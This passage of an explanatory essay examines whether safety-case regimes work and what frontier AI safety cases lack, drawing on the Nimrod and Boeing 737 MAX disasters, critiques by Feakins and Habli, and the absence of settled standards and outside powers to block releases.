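There is no good evidence on whether safety-case regimes reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics including Leveson have pointed this out. Comparing accidents before and after a regime was introduced wouldn't settle the question, because British industries mostly adopted safety cases after a disaster, and accidents would probably have fallen after an unusually bad period anyway. A disaster also tends to bring other changes at the same time, such as new equipment, new managers and more inspections. Major accidents are so rare that it might take decades to detect the effect of a regime that halved them, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that safety cases don't work.

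### How safety scientists criticise AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for leaving the safety case until after development. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. They also object to proposals for a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

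The paper's own example is an argument that the developer controls each of two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour, during a model's development, at its deployment and afterwards. For weapons, the supporting evidence includes filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and monitoring its use. The example is only a sketch, and many of its results are placeholders such as "X%".

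This would give a reviewer more to check than a set of final test scores. A reviewer could ask what the developer removed from the training data and why, much as someone could have asked why the Nimrod had a hot duct beside its fuel system. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can often calculate the effect of a thicker wing part, but nobody can reliably predict a frontier model's capabilities from its training method. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work well for such unpredictable systems. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on testing than aviation safety cases do.

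Habli and colleagues object that frontier AI safety cases assess a model's capabilities apart from the setting where people use it. They want developers to include the surrounding software, the people and the social setting in the argument. For example, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen will cause harm only if someone with bad intentions and the necessary materials uses it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support this view. The plane's MCAS flight-control software was dangerous because of how it interacted with a faulty sensor and with pilots who didn't know the software existed, and a review of the software alone could have missed both interactions.

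### What AI reviewers don't have

The Nimrod's reviewers had 30 years of flights to examine, though they used that record badly, and the FAA had long experience with earlier 737s. But developers often replace frontier models within months. A developer may argue that a new model closely resembles its predecessor, and the EU's Code of Practice allows some similar models to skip outside evaluation. The MAX shows the risk of relying on that argument, because a small change to a familiar design introduced the fatal hazard.

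AI reviewers also lack settled standards. Nuclear inspectors have a guide to what a safety case should contain and what commonly goes wrong with one, and car makers can follow an international standard that sets safety levels for components. Feakins and colleagues say that it isn't yet clear which hazardous events a frontier AI safety case should cover. Without an agreed list, a reviewer who suspects that a hazard is missing has little to cite, and a developer can reply that nobody required the case to cover it. Even where standards exist, regulators may not apply them. The Joint Authorities panel found that the FAA had followed outdated procedures and failed to apply its own rules, according to DW.

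Few current AI regimes give an outsider the power to block a release. The FAA had that power over the Boeing 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft and let it keep flying after the first crash, until a second one followed.
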